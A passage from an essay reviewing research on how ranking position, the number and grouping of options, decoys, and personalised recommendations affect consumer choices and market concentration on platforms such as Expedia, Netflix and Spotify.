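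Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li also found that people who could adjust a personalised ranking clicked more but bought less than people who received one they could not adjust. A platform or regulator that counted only clicks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about sales.

Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, used daily lists of the top 100 apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how one day's rank affected the next day's demand. Consumers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. This premium fell steeply after the first few places but remained substantial throughout the top 50. Consumers can also infer from a bestseller rank that many others have bought the app, so the $4.50 includes the value of that information as well as the benefit of being easy to find.

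Narayanan and Kalyanam applied regression discontinuity to Google ads in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (2015). The method required the scores of rival advertisers, which firms normally keep secret. A national retail chain had bought three of its competitors, and the four kept advertising separately for a while, so the researchers had data from all four firms for the same auctions.

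*Sridhar Narayanan* (Zimmerman, 2015), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that moving a search ad up the page raised clicks much less than simple comparisons suggested, and only at some positions. Some of the true effects were a third or a quarter of what the raw data implied. An ad in the top position got about 20% more clicks than the ad directly below it, but moving from third to second brought no increase, even though second place cost far more. Further down the right-hand side of the page, moving from sixth to fifth raised clicks by 16.7%. Position mattered more for small advertisers, and less when people searched for a specific brand or product.

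The direction of the bias is less certain than this suggests. Two years earlier, Kalyanam and Narayanan had reported in their patent filing that raw comparisons understated the effect of position, apparently using data from the same firms. In principle, raw comparisons could overstate the effect because Google's quality score lifts ads that people like, or understate it because little-known firms may pay for high positions to get noticed. The later article deserves more weight, but the reversal shows how much these estimates can depend on the analysis. In the filing, Kalyanam and Narayanan also examined sales and found a significant difference only between the fifth and sixth positions.

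Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, reused experiments that a search engine had run for other purposes. They too found that the benefit of a higher position varied widely between advertisers.

Extra clicks may also be worth little. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, used a large randomised allocation of ads on Bing to study people who searched for a brand by name. Rival firms took 6–20% of the brand's traffic when they held the top paid place and 1–3% when the brand held it. But 42.6% of the people who clicked on a rival's ad were back at Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 3.6–6% of those who clicked on the brand's own link. Many of those who returned quickly from a rival's site had probably clicked on the top link by mistake.

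Position may also affect choices for different reasons in web search and hotel search. Glick and colleagues found that rank affected clicks on search results partly through limited attention, but mainly because people relied on the search engine's reputation rather than that of individual websites. That makes sense if searchers have never heard of most of the sites. A hotel listing shows a price, a star rating and a review score, so a traveller needs to rely less on its place in the list.

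The table lists the figures that can reasonably be compared, but the rows measure different changes, so a larger number doesn't always mean a stronger effect.

| Source and setting | Change in position | Clicks | Purchases | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ursu, Expedia hotels in random order | Last place to first | Odds 5.6 times as high | Odds 5.5 times as high; no significant difference once opened | – |
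| Ursu, same data | One place | 0.19 percentage points | – | $2.64 (2016) or $1.92 (2018) |
| Greminger, same data | Middle of the list to the top | 40% of the average rate | 38% of the average rate | – |
| Earlier hotel studies without a random order | One place | – | – | About $0.25 to $35.32 |
| Carare, Apple's App Store | Unranked to top-ranked | – | – | About $4.50 |
| Zimmerman, Google ads | Second place to first | About 20% more | No significant difference, according to Kalyanam and Narayanan | – |
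| Zimmerman, Google ads | Third place to second | No increase | No significant difference, according to Kalyanam and Narayanan | – |
| Simonov and Hill, Bing ads | Rival takes the top paid place from the brand | Rivals' share of the brand's traffic rises from 1–3% to 6–20% | – | – |

Large retailers run randomised tests of their rankings, but these usually compare one whole ranking with another. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, for example, reports an experiment in which a large online retailer showed some customers a personalised ranking and others a list of bestsellers. The personalised ranking led customers to search and buy more. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one position, because both the products at the top and the match between products and customers changed.

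Expedia's searches from 2012 and 2013 remain unusually valuable. Habibi and colleagues still used them in 2026 to simulate shoppers for their proposed price tests. Shopping habits may have changed in the decade or more since the searches were made, so the direction of the position effect is more likely to apply to sites today than its exact size.

### Are published effects too large?

Effects found in experiments on choice architecture more broadly often do not last when others repeat the experiments or use the methods at scale. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones (publication bias). Small studies make this worse because their estimates vary a lot by chance, and only the large estimates tend to reach statistical significance.

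Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of choice architecture. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as its default or the effort each option takes, worked better than changes to the information people received. Ranking fits best with the structural changes. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, but still concluded that the interventions worked.

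Maier and colleagues replied in the same year with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the data with methods that estimate which results are missing, and the average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The studies varied so much that some interventions could still work well. The average combines defaults, reminders, food labels and other interventions, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. The size of the correction also depends on assumptions about unpublished studies.

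DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, reduced the problem of selective publication by collecting all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges raised the share who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8%. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. Most of the rest came from differences in what the trials tested.

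The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and other messages, so their 8% doesn't predict the effect of rankings, but the lesson about sample size still applies. The reading habits of 16 students could easily be a fluke, which is unlikely for a position effect measured across tens of thousands of random searches. Results that companies choose to publish also require some caution, even when millions of people took part. Most of Booking.com's tests fail, and engineers have more reason to write a paper about a ranking that raised bookings than about one that had no effect.

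## Do the number and grouping of options change choices?

A hotel's chance of being chosen also depends on how many hotels the platform shows at once, how it groups them and which ones it places side by side. Psychologists have studied the effects of all three decisions, but often with small groups of people, so publication bias may inflate these findings as it does others about choice architecture.

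Most of the debate has been about the number of options. Choice overload is a fall in purchases, decision quality or satisfaction caused by having more options. The CMA lists it among the practices that are usually or always harmful, but researchers have disagreed for years about how often it happens.

### The jam experiment and two reviews

Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice Is Demotivating*, set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store and displayed either 24 or six exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of the brand on display. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of its visitors used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller display.

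In a second experiment, which also used real products, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 options were less satisfied with their choice, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those with six. When Iyengar and Lepper offered a box of chocolates instead of cash as payment for taking part, 12% of the people with 30 options accepted it, compared with 48% of those with six.

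Ong (2021), in *Predicting choice-averse and choice-loving behaviors in a field experiment with actual shoppers*, points out that shoppers in the jam study chose whether to approach the display, so the small one may have attracted mainly people who already wanted jam. This can't explain the whole gap, because a large difference remains when everyone who passed is counted. Of the 260 shoppers who passed the small display, 104 stopped and 31 bought jam, or about 12% of those who passed. Of the 242 who passed the large one, 145 stopped and four bought jam, or under 2%. The bigger worry is that the result rests on only 35 purchases.

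The overload effect also proved hard to repeat. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report no overload in a version with 504 shoppers at an upscale German supermarket or in a laboratory version with exotic chocolates. They then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations toward overload, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.12. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no detectable difference.

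Results vary widely around that average, even between groups in the same experiment. The table shows three pairs from the review. A positive number means the larger set led to worse results, and a negative number means it led to better ones.

| Options compared | Type of choice | Group or condition | Effect of the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Real | No ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72 |
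| 4 or 16 chocolates | Real | Ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Real | Under time pressure | 1.21 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Real | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | Hypothetical | Pencils described by six features | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | Hypothetical | Pencils described by one feature | −0.12 |

Each of these figures comes from 80 people or fewer, so none is precise. But they fit a later review by Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), which found that overload is more likely when the task is difficult (for example, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they want to choose with as little effort as possible. Once the review took these four conditions into account, the overall effect of the number of options was statistically significant.

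The two reviews' findings are more compatible than they seem. According to Ong, the later review also found an average effect near zero, across 7,202 participants, and its four conditions explained nearly 70% of the variation between results. The average would be near zero if more options helped some people about as much as they hurt others.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, show how this can happen. They assume that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the number at which it peaks varies between people and tasks. Suppose novices are most satisfied with 10 wines to choose from and experts with 20, and satisfaction falls equally fast on either side of each peak. An experimenter compares six wines with 24. For novices, six is four away from the peak and 24 is 14 away,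 so the larger set makes them less satisfied. For experts, the distances are reversed, so the larger set makes them more satisfied by the same amount. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the experiment would find no average effect, even though the number of wines affected almost everyone's satisfaction.

Zhang and Xu argue that the pattern of conflicting results in past experiments would be unlikely without a peak that moves in this way. Their argument is a good reason to think overload exists, but it's less helpful to a shop that needs to know where the peak is. As of 2021, Ong knew of nobody who had used the four conditions to predict overload before running an experiment.

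### Field tests with real shoppers

In the largest online test, customers were most likely to buy a recommended product when the message they received contained two. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the experiment, which covered 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the set-up. When a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy anything within five minutes, an automated message recommended one to four products. The first was always the product the customer had asked about, and an algorithm chose the rest. Purchases became less likely beyond two products, and the drop was larger for expensive items, and larger for beauty products, electronics and food than for clothing.

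As much as 64% of the drop came from people not clicking on anything in the message. They were put off before they had inspected any product, so the effort of comparing products in detail can't have been the main cause. Long and colleagues suggest that people anticipated regretting a wrong choice. A message with four products may also look more like an advertisement and less like an answer to the customer's question. The experiment counted only purchases made from the message, so it may have missed customers who bought elsewhere on the site.

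Ong ran his own experiment in a large Chinese supermarket. On randomly chosen days, the store removed some varieties from the shelves of 24 product lines, such as Oreo biscuits, while ceiling cameras recorded 35,694 shoppers. On average, the number of varieties didn't affect the chance of a purchase. But more variety led to more purchases in lines where over 60% of the opinions in a separate survey were favourable, and to fewer in less popular lines. Ong's explanation is that people often buy an unfamiliar variety just to try it. If most people like most flavours of a biscuit, shoppers will probably like one picked at random, and a bigger range gives them more to try. But shoppers may take a bigger range as a sign that a random pick will probably disappoint if tastes are sharply divided.

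The average comes from just 48 observations, two days for each product line, so it is less certain than one might expect from 35,694 shoppers. Still, it agrees with an earlier study of an online store, also cited by Ong, in which large cuts in variety left sales unchanged. But the store never told those researchers how it chose which customers saw the smaller range.

Studies of other platforms also find mixed effects. Aparicio, Prelec and Zhu (2025), in *Choice Overload and the Long Tail*, report a field experiment on a travel site in which a shorter menu helped some customers but deprived others of niche options they wanted. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* found that a growing range of options on a food delivery platform brought in new customers but made existing ones order less often. A company's conclusion about whether more options are better could therefore depend on whether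 it measured sign-ups or repeat orders.

Wang, Luo and Lin (2023), in *Estimating assortment size effects on platforms*, estimated that up to 18% of active users of a home-cooked meal platform had so many options that it reduced sales. Without an experiment, they relied on each kitchen's fixed delivery range, which gave otherwise similar customers different numbers of kitchens to choose from. Karthick, Majumdar and Bose (2024), in *Problem of plenty?*, found that Airbnb bookings first rose and then fell as the amount of choice and information increased. This is only an association, because places with very many listings may differ in other ways that affect bookings.

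Click rates can be a misleading measure of choice overload. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations of academic articles and found lower click rates when more were shown at once, which it interpreted as a sign that users quickly feel overloaded. Yet a display of ten articles received twice as many clicks in total as a display of one. Readers found more articles they wanted to open, but the click rate fell because each article competed with nine others for their attention.

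Most of these results concern sets that people can take in at a glance, or ranges that they know to be large. A ranked list of 800 hotels is different because most travellers never look past the first few dozen, so adding 200 more at the bottom should make little difference to their choices. Overload seems more likely in a message, a row of recommendations or a page of subscription plans than at the end of a list of search results.

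### Splitting a category in two

Grouping can change choices even if the options stay the same. People tend to divide things fairly evenly among whatever categories they are given. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call this partition dependence. They found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread treats over future periods and picked several items from a menu.

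Take an employee who pays €300 a month into a savings plan and splits it evenly over the categories on the form.

| Categories on the form | Money in stocks | Money in bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks; bonds | €150 | €150 |
| Domestic stocks; international stocks; bonds | €200 | €100 |
| Stocks; domestic bonds; international bonds | €100 | €200 |

The employee puts twice as much into stocks with the second form as with the third, although both lead to the same investments. Most people also have their own preferences, which weaken the effect. An employee who would ideally put 40% into stocks but ends up halfway between that and an even split would put in 45% with the first form and 53% with the second. Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences.

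An even split can't explain how someone picks a single item, such as one hotel for one trip. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, tested single-item choices with 299 online participants. Each participant chose one item from each of four six-item menus (films, books, magazines and charities), and a few, picked at random, received something they had chosen. Every menu had two categories of three items. The items in one category were listed on separate lines, while those in the other were listed together on one line. For example, a menu might list three animal charities separately and then offer "an environment-based charity" followed by three names.

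Listing a category's items on separate lines rather than a shared one raised the category's share of choices by an average of 36 percentage points. Animal charities received 85% of choices when they had separate lines and 53% when they shared one. For behavioural science books, the figures were 79% and 32%. Participants typed out their choice, so an item on a shared line took no more effort to pick than any other. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that grouped items on real sites often take longer to reach.

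Experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues support the explanation that people favor separately listed options because they take the layout as a clue to what others usually choose, much as they might trust a ranking. For example, a customer who sees a menu with a line for each whisky and a single line for all the gins might infer that most customers come for whisky. Separate lines might instead work by attracting more attention, but then the effect should reverse when all the options are unpleasant, because attending to an unpleasant option makes people less likely to choose it. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for this reversal and didn't find it.

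*Comparison, Grouping, and Preference* gives another reason why sharing a line with other options might make an option less appealing. People mostly compare options within a group, and if each has real strengths and weaknesses, comparing them draws attention to what each one lacks. A hotel grouped with three rivals would then look worse than the same hotel on its own.

Results from Zax, Bass and colleagues suggest that physically separating options isn't always enough to produce partition dependence, although the researchers don't dispute that the effect exists. They returned to one of Fox and colleagues' experiments, in which people chose sweets distributed among bowls. In three new experiments with 300 participants, they found no clear evidence that the bowls affected what children chose.

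### Rows, menus and filters

Streaming services and shops often split categories. Suppose a streaming page shows five films in each row before the viewer presses an arrow to see more. A single crime row would show five crime films. If the service replaces it with one row for detective stories and another for courtroom dramas, ten are visible, even though the catalogue hasn't changed. The extra row also pushes the films below it further down the page, which may reduce clicks on them, as Kang and colleagues' eye-tracking study suggested.

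The split could therefore help crime films in three ways. It makes more of them visible, viewers may infer from the two rows that crime is popular, and a viewer who is picking several films for the week may take one from each row. Only the first effect follows from the layout alone. The other two are extrapolated from experiments with written menus and small prizes, and their size on a real streaming page is unknown.

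Menus and filters also divide options into categories. A travel site can offer "hotels", "apartments" and "hostels" as separate filters, or combine apartments and hostels under "other places to stay". A filter has a stronger effect than a row title once someone uses it, because ticking "hotels" removes every apartment from the results. But travellers who use filters often know what they want, and grouping affects people with strong preferences least.

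### Decoys and middle options

How good an option looks can depend on the options shown with it. Suppose a traveller is choosing between hotel A, at €80 with a rating of 7.5, and hotel B, at €120 with a rating of 9. The site then adds hotel C, at €130 with a rating of 8.8. Nobody should want C, since it costs more than B and has a lower rating, but it gives the traveller an easy reason to prefer B. This gain for B is called the decoy effect. It conflicts with a basic assumption of standard choice theory, that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

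If the site instead adds hotel D at €170 with a rating of 9.4, B becomes the middle option. People tend to choose an option more often when it is in the middle, which is called the compromise effect.

Huber, Payne and Puto showed the decoy effect in 1982 and Simonson the compromise effect in 1989, both mainly with hypothetical choices between products described by a few attributes. Later work found the decoy effect less reliable. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that it typically appeared when numbers described every feature, but not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a quality score. The same year, Yang and Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts reliably produced the effect.

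*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (Wu and Cosguner, 2020) offers notable evidence that decoys, options that are plainly worse value than another on offer, affect real purchases. It used sales records from a large online jeweller to estimate how diamonds sold when the site also listed a decoy. Shoppers noticed the pair only an estimated 11–25% of the time, but when they did, the better diamond sold 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast. These estimates come from a statistical model of past sales, and the jeweller hadn't placed the decoys at random.

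The diamond result doesn't really contradict the failures. Online shops describe diamonds by weight, standard grades and price, so it is easy to see when one is worse than another. Hotels come with photographs, maps and reviews, so few are clearly worse than another in every respect. Decoys are therefore a more realistic concern for subscription plans or phone storage sizes than for hotel searches. The compromise effect doesn't need a clearly inferior option, but a shopper who picks the middle option may also be sensibly guessing that it suits a typical buyer.

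### Look-alikes, highlighted offers and badges

A product can also be easier to overlook when a similar-looking one appears nearby. Nguyen (2026), in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search*, analysed more than 800,000 searches at a mid-sized online retailer and compared clicks on the same product across different searches. An office chair, for example, may appear beside a nearly identical chair in one search and among quite different chairs in another. A product got more clicks when nothing else in the results looked much like it. The gain was about 5% of the click rate that random choice would produce. On a page of 24 products that gets one click, random choice gives each product a 4.2% chance, so the gain would be about 0.2 percentage points.

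The gain was larger for products that matched the search well, and it roughly doubled when the written descriptions were also very similar. When two products looked almost identical, shoppers chose the one higher on the page about two-thirds of the time, but chose the better match for the search only slightly more than half the time. Shoppers seem to treat similar-looking products as interchangeable and take the first one they see.

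The searches were real, but the retailer didn't randomize which products appeared next to each other, so the results are associations. The extra clicks led to a purchase 5–7% less often than usual. Total activity on the page didn't measurably change, which suggests that a product that stands out mostly takes clicks from others. The findings also suggest that decoys are harder to use effectively, because a decoy has to resemble the product it is meant to help. If shoppers don't notice that the decoy is worse, it may just make that product stand out less.

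Platforms can deliberately make an option stand out. A column from CEPR, a network of economists, describes a study of an online shop's purchase records by Helmers and colleagues. They found that existing products sold better when the shop recommended them on the page of a new product that was getting a lot of attention.

Badges can have a similar effect while also giving buyers information about quality. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site and found that a "top rated seller" badge increased demand. The badge helped most in categories where few other sellers had one, and it helped sellers with short track records more than established ones. Buyers had good reason to respond because sellers earned the badge through their performance. They have much less reason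 to respond to a badge that sellers can get by paying more commission, but it may attract just as much attention.

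## Do recommendations change tastes and markets as well as attention?

Like a badge or a prominent spot, a recommendation can draw attention to a product. When a streaming service lists a film under "Top picks for you", more viewers notice it, and they can also infer from the label that the service predicts they will like it, based on their past viewing. Seeing that prediction may even change how much they enjoy the film.

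Buyers are better off when an accurate recommendation helps them discover a film or learn that it suits them. But if recommendations also change buyers' tastes, their satisfaction is no longer good evidence that the recommendations were accurate.

### Getting songs and films noticed

In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) compared songs' streams before and after major Spotify playlists added or dropped them. Because Spotify may add songs that are already gaining popularity, which could make this comparison misleading, they also used regression discontinuity to compare songs just inside and just outside Spotify's algorithmic top-50 lists. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (2021), they report that playlists had large and statistically significant effects on a song's success.

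Playlists play on automatically, so some of the extra streams may come from people who just let the music run. Starting a film is usually a more deliberate choice. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how recommendations affect that choice on Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They used data on what about two million American users watched over 35 days in early 2025. Their model predicts what each person will watch from past viewing, and adds a bonus for titles that the homepage recommends. Netflix varies its recommendations slightly at random to learn about tastes, which helps separate the effect of a recommendation from what the viewer already liked. To check the model, the researchers ran a randomised experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they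 actually switched to.

According to the model, the chance that a user watches something on a given day would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it used matrix factorisation, an older technique that infers tastes from patterns in what people have watched. The last figure could be too high, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of the technique, or too low, because viewers would probably come to trust worse recommendations less.

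Recommended titles do well partly because Netflix shows them to people who would have watched them anyway. These invented numbers show how Zielnicki and colleagues separate that from the effect of the recommendation:

| Chance of watching a title | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewer | 1% | 3% |
| Viewer Netflix would target | 16% | 30% |

A targeted viewer who gets the recommendation is 29 percentage points more likely to watch than an average viewer who doesn't. Existing taste accounts for 15 of those points, because without the recommendation a targeted viewer has a 16% chance of watching and an average viewer has a 1% chance. The recommendation would raise the average viewer's chance to 3%, which accounts for another two points. It raises the targeted viewer's chance by 14 points, and the 12 points beyond the average viewer's boost make up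 the rest. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated almost the same shares for a typical recommended title: 51.3%, 6.8% and 41.9%, respectively.

So showing a title to any viewer does little compared with showing it to a viewer it suits. The model's bonus also includes whatever viewers learn from a recommendation, so the 6.8% reflects more than whether they notice the title. All but one of the authors worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and they make no precise claim about whether viewers end up better off.

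### Learning whether a film is worth watching

To separate the effect of the information in a recommendation from the effect of simply noticing an item, researchers need items that people notice without having them recommended. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) created such items on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that suggests films but doesn't stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly split them into three groups of 250. The site recommended films from the first group, asked users how much they expected to like films from the second, showing only the title and poster, and did neither with the third.

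The experiment ran for about six months in 2021. The table shows how often users watched each kind of film, by two measures. One counts any film a user rated during the experiment. The stricter one counts a film only if there is better evidence that the user watched it recently, such as having earlier marked it as unwatched.

| What the site did with the film | Watched, strict measure | Watched, by ratings |
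|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Asked about it in a survey | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended it | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the strict measure, getting people to notice a film added only 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it added another 1.8. On the looser measure, the two effects are almost equal. The strict measure is more believable here because survey participants were asked to rate films they had already seen, perhaps years earlier.

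Users found much of the information by looking it up themselves. A recommendation made them 4.5 percentage points more likely to open a film's details page, from a base of 1.2%, while the survey had no such effect. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predicted rating, but only for films they had been unsure about. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, that information mattered most for less experienced consumers.

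Some of the 1.8 points may still come from users noticing the recommended films. These films sat at the top of the homepage, where users could see them on several visits, while a survey question came up only once or twice. The participants were also volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, so they probably paid more attention to predicted ratings than most people do.

Personal recommendations are most informative when tastes differ. In a large online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, found that ordinary ratings helped buyers when everyone agreed on which product was better. When preferences varied, ratings did not help, but algorithmic recommendations did. For example, a film's average rating doesn't show whether it would suit a horror fan or a romance fan.

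### Ratings that change what people like

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested whether a predicted rating affects people's opinion of something they have just watched. In one laboratory experiment, according to Adomavicius's slides, participants rated 105 television shows and then watched an episode of another. Before the episode, they saw what looked like a personal prediction of how much they would like it, either 4.5 or 1.5 stars, which the researchers had made up. Their own ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The size of the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so they weren't simply repeating the last number on the screen.

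Willingness to pay is a somewhat better measure of enjoyment than the rating someone gives, because people who can't decide between three and four stars may lean on whatever hint they have. Adomavicius and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, attached random star ratings to songs and presented them as personal predictions. Each extra star raised what participants would pay by 10–15%, according to Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015). The ratings still had an effect when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price. The three experiments had only 169 participants in total, all of them college students according to The Lowdown Blog (2018).

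A larger experiment found no such influence on which songs people chose. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, gave 1,107 people, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two of ten songs from the American charts of 1968. Some saw star ratings, some saw download counts and some got a recommendation after their first purchase. None of these changed the songs' market shares, although people who saw them listened to more music. The songs' position on the screen did change their shares, even though participants spent an average of almost 17 minutes on the site.

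Both sets of results can be right. Naming a price for one song is hard, so a star rating gives people something to start from. Choosing the best two of ten songs only requires comparing them, and the participants had time to listen to them all. The ratings in the larger experiment also reflected the choices of an earlier group, so they mostly pointed to songs that people would have liked anyway. False ratings would have been a tougher test. Recommendations therefore seem more likely to change valuations when people can't easily compare the alternatives, but nobody has shown that people's tastes then change lastingly.

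Even a temporary shift in ratings can cause problems, because recommenders learn from them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that distorted ratings give the system an inaccurate picture of what people like. If it wrongly predicts that someone will love a comedy and the person then rates the comedy too highly, the prediction appears correct. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings, and none removed the bias.

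### How two equal songs drift apart

Clicks can distort recommendations in much the same way. The system shows some items more than others, people click on what they see, and the system treats those clicks as evidence of what people like. It then shows the same items even more. This feedback loop can produce popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than their appeal warrants.

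Suppose 1,000 people visit a music site each day, and 80% of them look at the first song and 40% at the second. Songs A and B are equally good, so 10% of the people who look at either song click on it. On day one, the site orders them at random for each visitor, and A happens to get 62 clicks and B 58. From then on, the site puts the song with more clicks first. A gets 80 clicks a day (1,000 × 80% × 10%) and B gets 40.

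| End of day | A's clicks | B's clicks | A's share of clicks | A's share if the site shows only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 142 | 98 | 59% | 71% |
| 6 | 462 | 258 | 64% | 89% |
| 11 | 862 | 458 | 65% | 94% |

After 11 days, A looks nearly twice as popular because it got four extra clicks on the first day. When the site shows both songs, it can correct the mistake by dividing each song's clicks by the number of people who looked at it. From day two to day 11, that gives 10% for both songs (800 out of 8,000 for A and 400 out of 4,000 for B). When the site shows only the leader, it collects no more data on B. It would have to show B to some visitors to get more, which is one reason for Netflix's random variation.

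Popularity bias can also arise without a feedback loop. If 50 people have watched a documentary and five million have watched a thriller, the system has much more data on who enjoys the thriller. When it can't predict which viewers would like the documentary, the thriller is the safer recommendation, even for some people who would have preferred the documentary.

The Music Lab experiment tested what happens when people can see one another's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 participants listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked for free. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. This second group was divided among separate copies of the market, each with its own download counts. If quality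 alone decided success, the same songs would have been the most popular in every copy.

Showing listeners the download counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers made the counts more influential. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly. The version with more influential counts also sorted the songs by downloads, so it combined social influence with position. That could help explain why Antenore and colleagues found that position mattered and download counts didn't.

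Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, later ran a similar music market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered. A feedback loop can therefore determine which of several similar songs becomes a hit, but it is less likely to keep an excellent song unpopular.

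### Do recommenders favour hits or niche items?

Online shops can stock far more than physical ones, and early studies found that online buyers moved away from the most popular products. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that recommenders could instead steer buyers towards popular products, because the usual algorithms rely on past sales and so favour products that already sell.

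They also pointed out that each person's purchases can become more varied while the market becomes more concentrated. If ten readers each buy a different book and a shop then persuades all ten to buy the same second book, every reader has a wider selection than before, but that second book accounts for half of all sales.

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, report a randomised experiment at a large retailer. "People who bought this also bought" recommendations made sales less diverse overall than having no recommendations. Niche products gained sales, but popular ones gained more.

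Later experiments on streaming services suggest the opposite. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) note that personal recommendations on Spotify spread listening across more content than giving everyone the same recommendations. Their own experiment covered 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the period.

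They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four films each have a quarter of all plays, the index is 0.25; if one film has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.52. The improvements reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The top 5% of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones, and the less popular half of the catalogue barely gained. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so subscribers weren't put off by seeing fewer hits.

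These findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies compare recommenders with different things. Lee and Hosanagar compared a fairly simple recommender with none, while the Netflix experiment compared a very advanced one with a slightly older version. The choice of algorithm greatly affects concentration. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, going back to matrix factorisation would raise the concentration of Netflix viewing by 37.5%, and recommending the most popular titles to everyone would raise it by 42.5%. A small shop with a simple recommender and little data may well still push its customers towards bestsellers.

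The Netflix result also has limits. Every author worked for the company during the project. Sixty days is too short to show whether film-makers respond by making different films, or whether a small advantage in exposure builds up over years.

### Can a recommender harm competition by accident?

Fletcher and colleagues argue that biases arising from prediction itself can make recommenders weaken competition between suppliers, even if the platform doesn't deliberately favour any seller. Besides popularity bias, they discuss incumbency bias, which helps established items because the system has more data on them.

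In *Biased Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition*, Fletcher, Ormosi and colleagues use a simplified theoretical model to show how biased recommendations can dampen competition. Suppose a new seller offers a better and cheaper blender than the market leader. The recommender has few sales records for the new blender, so it shows it to few people, and few new sales are recorded. The leader keeps some customers it would lose if buyers found the new blender quickly, so it has less reason to cut its price or improve its product. The new seller also gains less from having made a better blender.

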